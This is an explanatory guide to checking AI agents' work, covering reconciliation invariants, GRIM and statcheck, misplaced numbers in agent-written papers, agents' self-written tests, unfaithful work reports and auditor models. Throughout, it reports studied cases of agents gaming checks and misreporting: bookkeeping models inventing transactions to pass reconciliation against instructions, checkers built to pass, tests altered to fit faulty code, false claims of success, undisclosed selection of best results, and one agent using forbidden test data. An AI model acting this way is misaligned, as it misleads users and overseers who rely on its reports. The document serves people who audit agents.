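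Data tables have invariants too. When an agent adds customer details to a table of 5,000 orders, the result should still have 5,000 rows if each order matches one row in the customer table. But if 40 orders have no matching customer and drop out, and another 40 belong to customers who are listed twice, the result still has 5,000 rows but only 4,960 distinct orders. Counting distinct order numbers as well as rows exposes both problems. The agent should report both counts before and after every join.

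Shares of a whole must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For example, three equal shares rounded to one decimal place add up to 99.9%. This check is useful when the shares come from separate sources, but not when the agent has divided each category by the sum of the categories it listed. Those shares always add up to 100%, even if the agent forgot the largest category. To catch such an omission, the reader has to compare the sum of the categories with an outside total.

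### GRIM and statcheck

Scientists have developed similar tests for published results. GRIM, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, detects averages that are impossible given the number of answers. Suppose 20 people rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the reported mean was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. The closest possible sums, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.47 can't be right.

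The reader still doesn't know which number is wrong. If one person skipped the question, 19 ratings adding up to 66 would give a mean of 3.47, and the mistake would be in the number of people.

GRIM works best on small groups. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch about 80% of means whose decimals were random. With 80 answers, it would catch about 20%. With 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test catches nothing.

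Statcheck is a program that recomputes p-values from the statistics papers usually print next to them. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If a report gives a *z* statistic of 1.70 and a p-value of 0.045, recomputing the p-value for the usual two-sided test gives 0.089, which most scientists would not call significant. The reported value would be right for a one-sided test, so the author may just have used one without saying so.

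*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that a run of statcheck on about 250,000 p-values found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The share of p-values that were wrong could be much lower. If each paper reports ten p-values, an error rate of 7% per p-value is enough to give about half of the papers at least one error.

A reader can apply both tests to an agent's report with a calculator or a free program, without access to the data. The tests are most likely to catch numbers that the agent retyped, remembered or invented. An agent that calculates everything in code will usually pass, even if it analyzed the wrong people.

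### Books that agents forced to balance

A balancing entry, which accountants call a plug, exists only to make two totals agree. The "adjustment" of 75 in the invoice example is a plug, and it is worse than the omission it hides because it removes the difference that would have led someone to the missing invoice.

Penrose, a New York company, observed agents doing this in AccountingBench, a test in which AI models kept a year of books for a real software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the stronger models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants'. Errors later accumulated until the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

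The models had nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose explained, in passages that readers quoted in a forum discussion copied on frontpage, that a model can pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers add up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The quoted passages don't give the frequency of the problem, and the models date from 2025. Still, the passages show that an instruction alone is a weak safeguard when an agent has to pass a check to continue.

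In The CAS Cache's *The Books Only Appeared to Be Overstated by $527k*, an accountant describes a milder case, in which an entrepreneur had let an agent work in his accounting software. The agent apparently couldn't match customers' payments to existing invoices, so it entered them as new transactions in a category called "Ask My Accountant". Some other transactions were missing. The books did not come close to matching the bank accounts, and the accountant found the problems by going through several months of bank reconciliations. This is a single anecdote, but the check worked here because the agent couldn't change the bank's records.

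*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how pressure to make numbers agree affects six AI models. Each model received bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from fictional businesses and had to write the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. In about a third of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted one another, for example about a closing balance, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

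On the other cases, the best model's balance sheet was exactly right 46% of the time. Some models failed mainly at adding up their own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 7%. A reader who has the entries in a spreadsheet can catch this error by totaling them there.

Tumpati and colleagues then automated that comparison for three models. A program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, listed the differences from the reported one, and let the model revise its answer once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the rate at which the models identified contradictory documents fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash.

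This part of the test included only 23 contradictory cases, so the declines amount to 12, 4 and 3 cases, and the smallest could easily be chance. Tumpati and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. If a model misses a contradiction and is then told that its current assets are off by $2,800, the message steers it toward making the figures agree, when it should check whether the documents can agree at all.

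Results are better when accountants stay in charge. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants using AI bookkeeping tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality.

### When a match is good evidence

The comparison figure has to come from outside the agent's work. An agent may report that its ledger total of 925 matches a control total of 925, but if it calculated both from the three invoices it entered, they would match even if it had missed others. Tests that an agent writes for itself can have the same weakness, as can a bank reconciliation if the agent built the books from the bank statement, or a balance sheet if it calculated equity by subtracting liabilities from assets. The user should take the figure from the bank, the supplier or the source system, and keep it where the agent can't edit it.

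Keeping some figures from the agent until it delivers the work may also help, as the reader does with the random vectors in Freivalds' test. An agent that doesn't know the total should be 1,000 can't add a plug to reach it. But it also can't use the total to find its own mistakes, and the *FinBalance* results suggest that such feedback is valuable. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent the overall total and hold back the hash total or the department totals.

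The user should also set the tolerance, the largest difference she will accept, before she sees the result. Otherwise she may decide that whatever difference appears is small enough. A tolerance of 1% on Husain's $4.21 million would let through a missing invoice of $42,000. For payments and invoices, which the agent copies rather than estimates, the tolerance should be zero. Estimates and rounded figures need some allowance, which the user can work out in advance. For instance, if ten percentages are each rounded to one decimal place, their sum can differ from 100% by at most half a percentage point.

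Even a difference within the tolerance should appear in the deliverable, because two large errors can nearly cancel out and leave a small net difference. *OfficeTown* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, includes a case with a $42.50 difference in a company's card payments. The accompanying memo lists the settlement records and fee details needed to investigate it. The agent has to explain what it can and identify the missing evidence before anyone adjusts the books. The amount is trivial, but an agent that wrote it off as "card fees" would be guessing, and the same guess could hide a much larger difference the next month.

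A user can ask for the report of differences first and approve any corrections afterwards. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, a guide to its Cowork agent, suggests that users specify whether they want a reconciliation report, correcting entries or both. If a user asks for both at once, the agent could remove a difference before the user has seen it.

If the agent has already made corrections, the user can look for plugs by filtering the ledger for entries with no source document. Entries in accounts with names like "miscellaneous" or "suspense" are also worth checking, as is any entry whose amount exactly equals an earlier difference.

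## Deliverables that look checkable and are not

Suppose a reader searches an agent's result files for a reported result of 0.9992 and finds it. The more often the same search would succeed for a wrong number, the less this match confirms the result. In one set of papers written by agents, such searches succeeded for about nine wrong numbers in ten.

### How much a passed check is worth

Let *a* be the share of right results that pass a check, and *b* the share of wrong results that pass it. (In the earlier cost model, *b* is one minus the detection rate.) A pass multiplies the odds that a result is right by *a*/*b*. If 80% of results are right, the odds before the check are 4 to 1. A check that passes every right result and a tenth of the wrong ones raises them to 40 to 1, or about 98%. If right and wrong results pass about equally often, *a*/*b* is close to 1 and a pass barely changes the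 odds, so the check is uninformative even if few results pass it.

In AppWorld, a test in which agents do errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, an agent can record its own status as "success" or "fail". Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reports that two of the agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

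In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and 114 failed its integrity check. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed all 540 judgments to find out what had gone wrong. They also took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched the agent's files by hand for the source of each one. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211 claims about results.

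The files supported 158 of the 211 claims. Of the other 53, only six had no source in the files. The remaining 47 were real numbers that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After the researchers reweighted their sample to represent the papers as a whole, such misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. These are some of their examples:

| Number | What the paper says it is | What it is in the files |
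|---|---|---|
| 0.9992 | Accuracy of the new method | Accuracy of the baseline it was compared with |
| 0.045 | Error of the new method | A standard deviation from another run |
| 0.144 | Error of one version of a model | Error of a different version |
| 1.57 | How many times more quantum operations a method needs | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Every supported claim passed a search for its number, but so did 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Suppose a reader checks 1,000 numbers this way and 800 are right. All 800 pass, and so do 174 to 190 of the 200 wrong ones. A number that passes therefore has an 81% to 82% chance of being right, up from 80% before the search.

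Many wrong numbers pass the search because agents' files contain so many numbers. If a log holds 20,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, each with four decimals, any particular value has about an 86% chance of appearing in it. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues made each reported number wrong by adding seven to its last decimal place. Nearly nine in ten still matched something in the files. The search would therefore miss most invented numbers as well as most misplaced ones.

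### A checker that compares the context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that asks whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes. It works in three steps:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, ignoring bulk data such as very long lists.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each entry, such as column headings and file names.
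3. It repeats the comparison for up to ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 if the paper reports 0.8749. It certifies the number only if the real value matches better than all of these and its score clears a fixed threshold.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", so the program certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting, so the program did not certify the result.

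Of the 85 claims the program certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. It passed 49% of the supported claims in the labeled sample and 13% of the unsupported ones, so *a*/*b* is about 3.7. At that ratio, a reader who starts 80% sure that a claim is supported can be about 94% sure after it passes. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment, because the program checks only where the number came from.

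The program certifies only about a quarter of all claims, but by the same calculation, a number it fails to certify still has about a 70% chance of being right. In the labeled sample, 80 of the 126 uncertified claims were traceable. The program often missed them because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, or because a log line happened to match better than the real source. A reader should look up uncertified claims by hand rather than treat them all as errors.

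Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognized 95% of the supported claims but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. The two worked better together. Among claims the researchers had not used to tune the program, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

An AI judge's verdict on a whole paper can depend on which model is judging. GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of 30 of the submissions on integrity. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the same 30 with the same instructions, it passed 12. The two judges agreed on 22 of them. Each was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so repeating one judge's assessment would not have revealed the disagreement.

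A judge may also check too few numbers. GPT-6 Astra gave the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost the same average integrity score, about 93%, but the program certified 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers and only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 had reported correctly. They have not confirmed this, but a reader who spot-checks only the headline numbers could also overrate a paper.

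### Code that reproduces the numbers but not the method

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, compared agents' research reports with the code delivered alongside them. They started with 188 repositories (folders of code and results) from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could not audit 92, mostly because data or model files were unavailable. In 28 of the other 96, the code did not match the report.

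A successful rerun is weak evidence that the report correctly describes what the code does. Of the 96 repositories, 68 had code that matched the report. Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 25 of those 68 (37%) and in eight of the other 28 (29%). A successful rerun therefore raises the probability that the code matches the report only from 71% (68 of 96) to 76% (25 of 33), and with counts this small, even that difference could be due to chance.

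The most common problem, found in ten cases, was a method that worked substantially differently from its description. One report credited a new technique with cutting prediction error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the evaluation code used a different technique, so someone who adopted the reported one might see no improvement. In another seven cases, test data had leaked into the model's development, and every rerun reproduces the inflated score.

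### Saved output that the code does not produce

Misplaced numbers, genuine quotations that don't support their claims, and spreadsheet values pasted where formulas should be all give false assurance. So does a saved chart or score that looks like it came from the code next to it. The crudest version is a script that prints a result someone typed into it. This seems to be rare. Lee and colleagues found it in two of 135 submissions, and Shen and colleagues in one of 96 repositories.

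More often, the package lacks something that it appears to contain. One repository in *Beyond the Text* had a reported image-quality score of 32.24. Its file list looked complete, but the file named after the required model was a web page. The auditors could run only the last part of the process, which gave 30.66. They recorded the result as blocked rather than wrong, because the code matched the description and the missing model could explain the gap.

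Released code is weak evidence that a reader can confirm a saved result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

### Tests written to fit the result

Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over $100. An agent misreads this as $100 or more, writes the code that way, and adds a test that an order of exactly $100 gets the discount. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), a paper on testing agent-written software, makes the general point that tests derived from the code will all pass if the code applies a wrong rule consistently.

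*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how little such tests reveal. Ten coding agents each built 73 software features in a total of 263 stages. The agents could write and run their own tests, and the researchers then ran hidden tests of the new behavior.

| Agent's own last test | Share of stages that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| All stages | 50.4% |

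By these figures, the agents' own tests passed in about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the incorrect ones, so *a*/*b* is only 1.1. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed and seemed to cover every requirement, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the first expectation that failed was stated in the written requirements or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. This is evidence against the objection that the hidden tests might check for things nobody had asked for.

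Agents also dismissed most test failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older problem. In only 23 of those did it first run the test on the original code to see whether the problem was already there.

When a correct test fails, an agent may also change the test to fit the faulty code instead of fixing the code. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that revises its code and tests together, most of the failed attempts passed the agent's own tests.

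The same weakness affects checks of whether a job is complete. One agent in *Into the Unknown*, running Claude Fable 5, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found this sort of lenient self-checking in 58.

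Later work then builds on the mistake. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of missing a mistake. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When the earlier code was right, agents did almost as well building on their own work as on human developers' work.

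### Evidence too bulky to read

An agent can deliver every log and intermediate file and still leave the reader unable to check anything. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their purpose-built program on all 135 submissions, 15 had result files so large that the program timed out after 20 to 40 minutes, and another 16 exceeded the 10 gigabytes of available storage. A person wouldn't get through those files either.

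A large folder can also lack a file that is essential for checking the work. *Into the Unknown* reports that 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files and records that the instructions had explicitly requested, such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a log for each training run. Extra files also weaken the remaining checks, because each added log makes a wrong number more likely to match something.

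In these cases, programs failed on bulky deliverables, and the bulk hid gaps. Finding out how often bulk misleads readers into trusting a result would take an experiment with people.

### Reports of unverified success

Agents usually end a task by summarizing what they did, and many users read only that summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The reports came from developers who chose to publish their sessions, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

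The false claims often accompanied real work. One agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and reported "All clean." It had kept only the summary line of the output, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. That line can appear even when the program finds errors, and a later check found one. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy." The service was healthy, but it was still running the older version without the fix.

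In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but it had never run the file it delivered.

Such claims take time to sort out. Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages, and the agent's recorded working time had a median of 5.6 minutes and an average of 12.7.

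Agents may falsely claim success less often when someone else can see the outcome. Advani studied simulated customer service by models that have since been replaced. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success 45% to 47% of the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the rate was 3%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

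### Carelessness and intent

A wrong number in a report looks the same whether the agent copied it from the wrong line by mistake or chose it because it was more flattering. The best available evidence of something like intent is a record showing that the agent already had information contradicting its report.

Most of the evidence on numbers suggests carelessness. In the judgments that Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed, submissions failed 52% of the criteria about whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical failures, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Even the six numbers with no source may not have been invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others without saving them. Shen and colleagues also caution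 that a mismatch between code and report does not imply intent.

Other evidence is harder to explain as carelessness. One agent in *AgentSWE*, running Qwen3.6, said that its research tool was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, although the judge had told it one round earlier that none of the citations matched. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Penrose's bookkeeping models invented transactions to pass a reconciliation, although they had been explicitly told not to.

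The labeled sample also covers only numbers, so it can't show how often agents invent actions. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. Some of those claims may be careless too, as with the four missing experiments.

If an agent is careless, a program that inserts numbers directly from labeled results, as SymGen does, will prevent many errors. If the agent is trying to pass the check, the user needs evidence that the agent can't alter. A deliverable rarely shows whether the agent was careless or trying to pass, so such evidence is the safer choice for important results.

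### What would this look like if the result were wrong?

Before spending time on a check of any format, a reader can ask whether the result would be different if the work were wrong. If it wouldn't, the check is uninformative and she needs a different one.

| What the reader has | How it could look the same with a wrong result | What would look different |
|---|---|---|
| A number that also appears in the files | It belongs to another run | The label on the entry it came from |
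| A chart saved in a notebook | An older version of the code drew it | A rerun after deleting all saved output |
| Passing tests written by the agent | The tests repeat its misreading | A test whose answer the reader worked out from the request |
| A folder of logs | Nobody has read them | The log line behind each main claim |
| A message that the new feature works | The agent tried an earlier version | Using the feature in the version delivered |

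If she can't tell, she can make the result wrong on purpose. In the shop example, she could copy the code, remove the discount, and run the agent's tests again. If they still pass, they don't test the discount at all. If they fail, they can detect a missing discount, but she still has to try an order of exactly $100 to find the misreading.

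## Leaving the check to a program or a second agent

A reader can also delegate many of these checks. A fixed program can confirm that a quotation exists, a total matches or a script runs. Deciding whether the quotation supports the claim or the script answers the question takes judgement. The reader can leave that to a second AI model, the auditor, which reads the work and flags whatever looks wrong.

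*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that takes judgement to find. An agent planned to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the code it wrote replaced the model entirely. Checking that the code ran would not have revealed the error, because finding it required comparing the code with the plan.

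### Eighteen claims instead of a hundred

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 10 are wrong. An auditor catches 90% of the wrong claims and also flags 10% of the right ones. It flags nine wrong claims and nine right ones, so a person has 18 to read. At five minutes each, that takes an hour and a half, while reading all 100 would take more than eight hours. One wrong claim remains among the 82 that nobody reads.

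Because most claims are right, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many claims the person still has to read. At 40%, the auditor would flag 36 right claims, and the person would have 45 to read. False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags as the agent improves. If only one claim in 100 is wrong, the auditor still flags about ten right ones, so roughly one flagged claim in eleven is actually wrong.

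### The same auditor on three kinds of record

The form of an agent's record affects how many errors an auditor finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves a checkpoint after every request to a tool. Each checkpoint holds the request, the result and the state of the investigation. The system files the checkpoints by round and keeps every version of the code.

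They compared this record with those of two other systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. Kosmos left 50 folders of notebooks, transcripts and other files. A general coding agent left one unstructured working folder of logs, code, data and figures. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and made 25 of them wrong, for instance by inflating a score or deleting a caveat. They did this five times with different selections. The same auditor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then searched each record for evidence against the claims.

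The researchers scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it finds with the share of its flags that are right. On DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints it scored 0.965 out of 1, about the score for missing one of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one sound claim. It scored lower on Kosmos's notebooks and on the coding agent's folder. With the reports but no record, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. It would have scored 0.667 by flagging all 50 claims, so the reports alone were of very little use to it.

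The errors it missed show why the form matters:

- Kosmos's report gave the coverage of one type of observation as 58.7% when it was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary of the dataset merely pointed to another file that held the true figure.
- The coding agent's report no longer warned that it had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.
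- The same report inflated some scores for rare types of star. Two of nine audits missed this, because several summaries mixed results from different versions of the model.

Queen and colleagues designed both the test and the winning system, DiscoveryAgent. The altered claims also differed between systems, so they had AI graders rate the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after they adjusted for difficulty. A larger limitation is that every planted error contradicted the record, so the test did not cover cases where an agent uses a bad method and reports it faithfully.

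Auditors did find some errors of that kind during real projects. In one project, an auditor traced suspicious predictions to test data that the agent had downloaded but was not allowed to use, and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers then resumed from a checkpoint saved before the download. In another, an auditor found that the agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which makes no biological sense.

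### Eight people and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an auditor helps people. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in the same AI-written paper, which contained 36 planted misstatements. Four had the paper and the code, and could search by keyword but not use AI tools. The other four also had the checkpoints and an auditor they could question.

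| | Paper and code | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings submitted by the whole group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |

The paper's claim that people found "14x" more errors compares 3.50 with 0.25. Its claim of "nine times" compares the shares of findings that matched, 42.4% and 4.8%. Both ratios depend on the one planted error that the group without the auditor found. If that group had found two, the first ratio would have been 7x.

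Only one group had an AI assistant, and that group also had a better record, so the study doesn't show how the checkpoints compare with an ordinary AI assistant that reads only the code. Even with the auditor, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors in their hour. Findings that matched no planted error may still have been real flaws in the paper.

### Fixed checks and a model auditor compared

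In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured both detection and false alarms in a series of preregistered studies, fixing the hypotheses and measures in advance. The studies used CrossAudit, a system in which code verifies whatever it can and a model from a different company reads the rest. In the main tests, a small Claude model wrote the programs and a GPT-5.6 model audited them.

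The table applies the measured rates to 100 items of which ten are wrong.

| Work and auditor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Items to read | Errors unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code, model | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17 | 7 |
| Scientific code, model given the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% | 71 | 1 |
| Scientific code, model given one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% | 40 | 3 |
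| Data tables, fixed program | 65.7% | 0% | 7 | 3 |
| Data tables, model | 46.4% | 2.9% | 7 | 5 |
| Data tables, program and model | 80.0% | 2.9% | 11 | 2 |

The general code was hard to audit because every faulty program had already passed the tests its author could see. The model read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading raised an objection serious enough to block the work. A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Even after eight readings, the auditor's approval was weak evidence that a program was correct, since about 8.5% of the unflagged programs would be wrong, compared with 10% before the audit.

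On scientific code, many false alarms came from how the task was described. Each program carried out one step of a larger problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged correct programs for not solving all of it. Naming the step as the deliverable nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor also caught somewhat fewer faults. A user should tell an auditor exactly what the agent had to deliver.

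For data tables, the program and the model found different faults. The program applied rules that Dong wrote from each table's documentation, and the model found some mixed units that those rules missed. In one row, the radii of three atoms had a range of 135 picometers but a mean of 1.6. The model pointed out that this was impossible, since at least one radius had to be 135 or more. The mean was in a different unit. But the model missed all 20 tables with a shuffled column and all 20 with duplicated rows, although a program can find exact duplicates in a moment.

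The contrast was sharpest for reported results. Dong planted 49 errors that made a report disagree with its results file or log, and the fixed checks caught all of them. Another 25 results were wrong in the same way in the report, results file and log, for example a thousand times too large. The fixed checks caught none of these because the three sources matched. The model flagged 23, usually by working out the answer from the code, though two of those flags were based on wrong calculations.

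Rerunning the program is safer than having a model do the arithmetic. Rerunning missed only four of the 74 planted errors, all in results so close to zero that the change fell within the comparison's default tolerance. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which research agents reviewed one another's studies, and also concludes that agents check reliably when they run the code.

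### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

A second model can also test whether an agent has described its work completely. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called AIRepr, in which one model analyzes the data and writes down its steps, code and conclusion. An inspector model receives only the written steps and minimal context, such as file names, and writes new code. If the two programs give the same result, the written steps contain what the inspector needed. A person can then judge the plain-language steps without reading the code.

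For Alex's November question, the description might say "add up the units in returned November orders". The inspector would also get five, so comparing the answers wouldn't reveal the error. But Alex could spot the word "units" much more easily in a one-line description than in the code.

Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 1,032 data-analysis tasks, and a human expert checked 350 of the automated assessments. Analyses that the inspector could repeat were more often correct, and asking the analyst to write steps that a person could follow improved the results. A match still doesn't prove that an analysis is correct. The inspector, GPT-4o, was also one of the five analysts, and a model may fill a gap in the description with the same unstated assumption it made the first time. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

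### Writing the checks before the work

Tests that an agent writes after its code often repeat the code's mistakes. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system that writes the checks first. A planner model splits a task into steps and writes the conditions that each step's output must meet. Some conditions are Python code, and others are written instructions for a verifier model. Another model then does the work. If its output fails any condition, it tries again, up to three times by default, before the planner makes a new plan.

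Xu and colleagues compared this with a version in which the verifier model judged by the step's instructions alone. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, writing the conditions in advance raised accuracy from 28.4% to 40.5% on hard programming tasks and from 29.0% to 41.2% on olympiad mathematics. It made almost no difference on questions that required combining several news articles (78.2% against 77.6%). With two other planners, it lowered accuracy on those questions, from 65.8% to 55.8% with o3 and from 79.0% to 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4. It may be easier to say in advance what a correct program must do than what a correct answer from unread articles will look like.

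These figures measure how often the system got the final answer right, not how many errors the conditions caught. Requiring work to pass every condition also means rejecting more good work. If a step has five conditions and each wrongly rejects 5% of good work, independently of the others, 23% of good outputs fail. The planner can also misread the request and write conditions that enforce the misreading. A user can catch this by reading the conditions before the work starts, when they are easy to change.

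### Errors that author and auditor share

An auditor may miss an error because it would have made the same one, and then its approval adds little.

Dong's results seem to support choosing an auditor from a different company. On scientific code, the model that had written the programs had a fault detection rate 46.9 percentage points lower than the GPT auditor's. On data tables, the same model flagged 67 of 140 sound tables, and at least 48 of those flags included a false statement about the file, such as a wrong row count. But the model was small, and its settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so its weakness could explain the gap just as well as a blind spot shared by writer and auditor.

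On general code, however, a stronger Claude model blocked far fewer faulty programs than the GPT auditor did. It objected to many faulty programs but rated the problems too minor to block the work. When Dong counted every objection, including those rated minor, the stronger Claude model flagged 59.1% of faulty programs and the GPT auditor flagged 34.5%. The Claude model also raised more false alarms, 34.0% against 19.3%.

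Adding auditors from several model families catches more faulty programs but also flags many correct ones. Twenty readings by three families caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 25 of those 32, the written instructions didn't settle what the program should do. If the raters are right, another model would not help much with those 25, because the missing information is what the user intended.

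### Verdicts that depend on the judge

Two capable judges can give the same paper different verdicts, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did on integrity. An auditor's instructions can also change its results. In one of Dong's tests, adding a sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct programs also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. An auditor's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and its instructions.

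A better record can make the choice of judge less important, because even a weaker judge can usually find evidence that is in an obvious place. Queen and colleagues repeated their test with two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Both scored nearly as well as Sol on DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints but fell further behind it on the other two records.

Some criteria also leave less room for opinion than others, as the MBABench judge's reliable verdicts on pasted values suggest.

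### Checking the auditor's report

Auditors also make false statements. In Dong's study of reported results, the model flagged 12 of the 74 sound items. Eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes in Dong's test materials, such as a wrong unit label. The other four rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that didn't exist. A reader can quickly tell the correct flags from the false ones only if each flag, like any other claim, comes with a locator and a reason. In Queen and colleagues' user study, one participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the auditor's objection, and the auditor withdrew the objection.

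An auditor should also distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the auditor couldn't check. Wang and colleagues audited their own research system and three others. They found 26 of 362 claims unverifiable for their system and 172 of 344 for the others. Confirmed contradictions were rare in both groups, at 3 and 14. When a model with web access rechecked the 198 unverifiable claims, it found support for 135 and contradictions for 35, and left the rest unresolved. People then reviewed 20 of the automated verdicts and changed six, all to "supported", mostly after finding run records that the automated audit hadn't used. An "unverifiable" verdict is therefore often a reason to ask for a missing file and only sometimes a sign of an error.

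The auditor may also exaggerate how much it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what auditing agents say they covered with transcripts of their work. In one security audit, the transcript confirmed that GPT-5.6 Luna had read every line of all 100 files, and the model also found all four planted defects. A program can make this comparison for any audit that keeps a log. An agent can read a file without understanding it, so planted defects are also useful.

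A user can test an auditor by planting errors in a copy of her own agent's work. If the auditor finds all of 20 planted errors, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of errors like those. Real errors may be harder to find. Dong cites a 2025 test in which no model found more than 21.1% of the mistakes in a set of published papers, and at most 6.1% of a model's flags were correct.

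For evidence about the real errors, she can read some of the claims that the auditor did not flag. Suppose the auditor is no better than Dong's was on general code, so that seven of the 83 unflagged claims are wrong. If she reads 30 of the 83 at random and recognizes any error she sees, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The reading takes two and a half hours at five minutes a claim, but she doesn't need to repeat it for every report if the agent, the auditor and the type of work stay the same.

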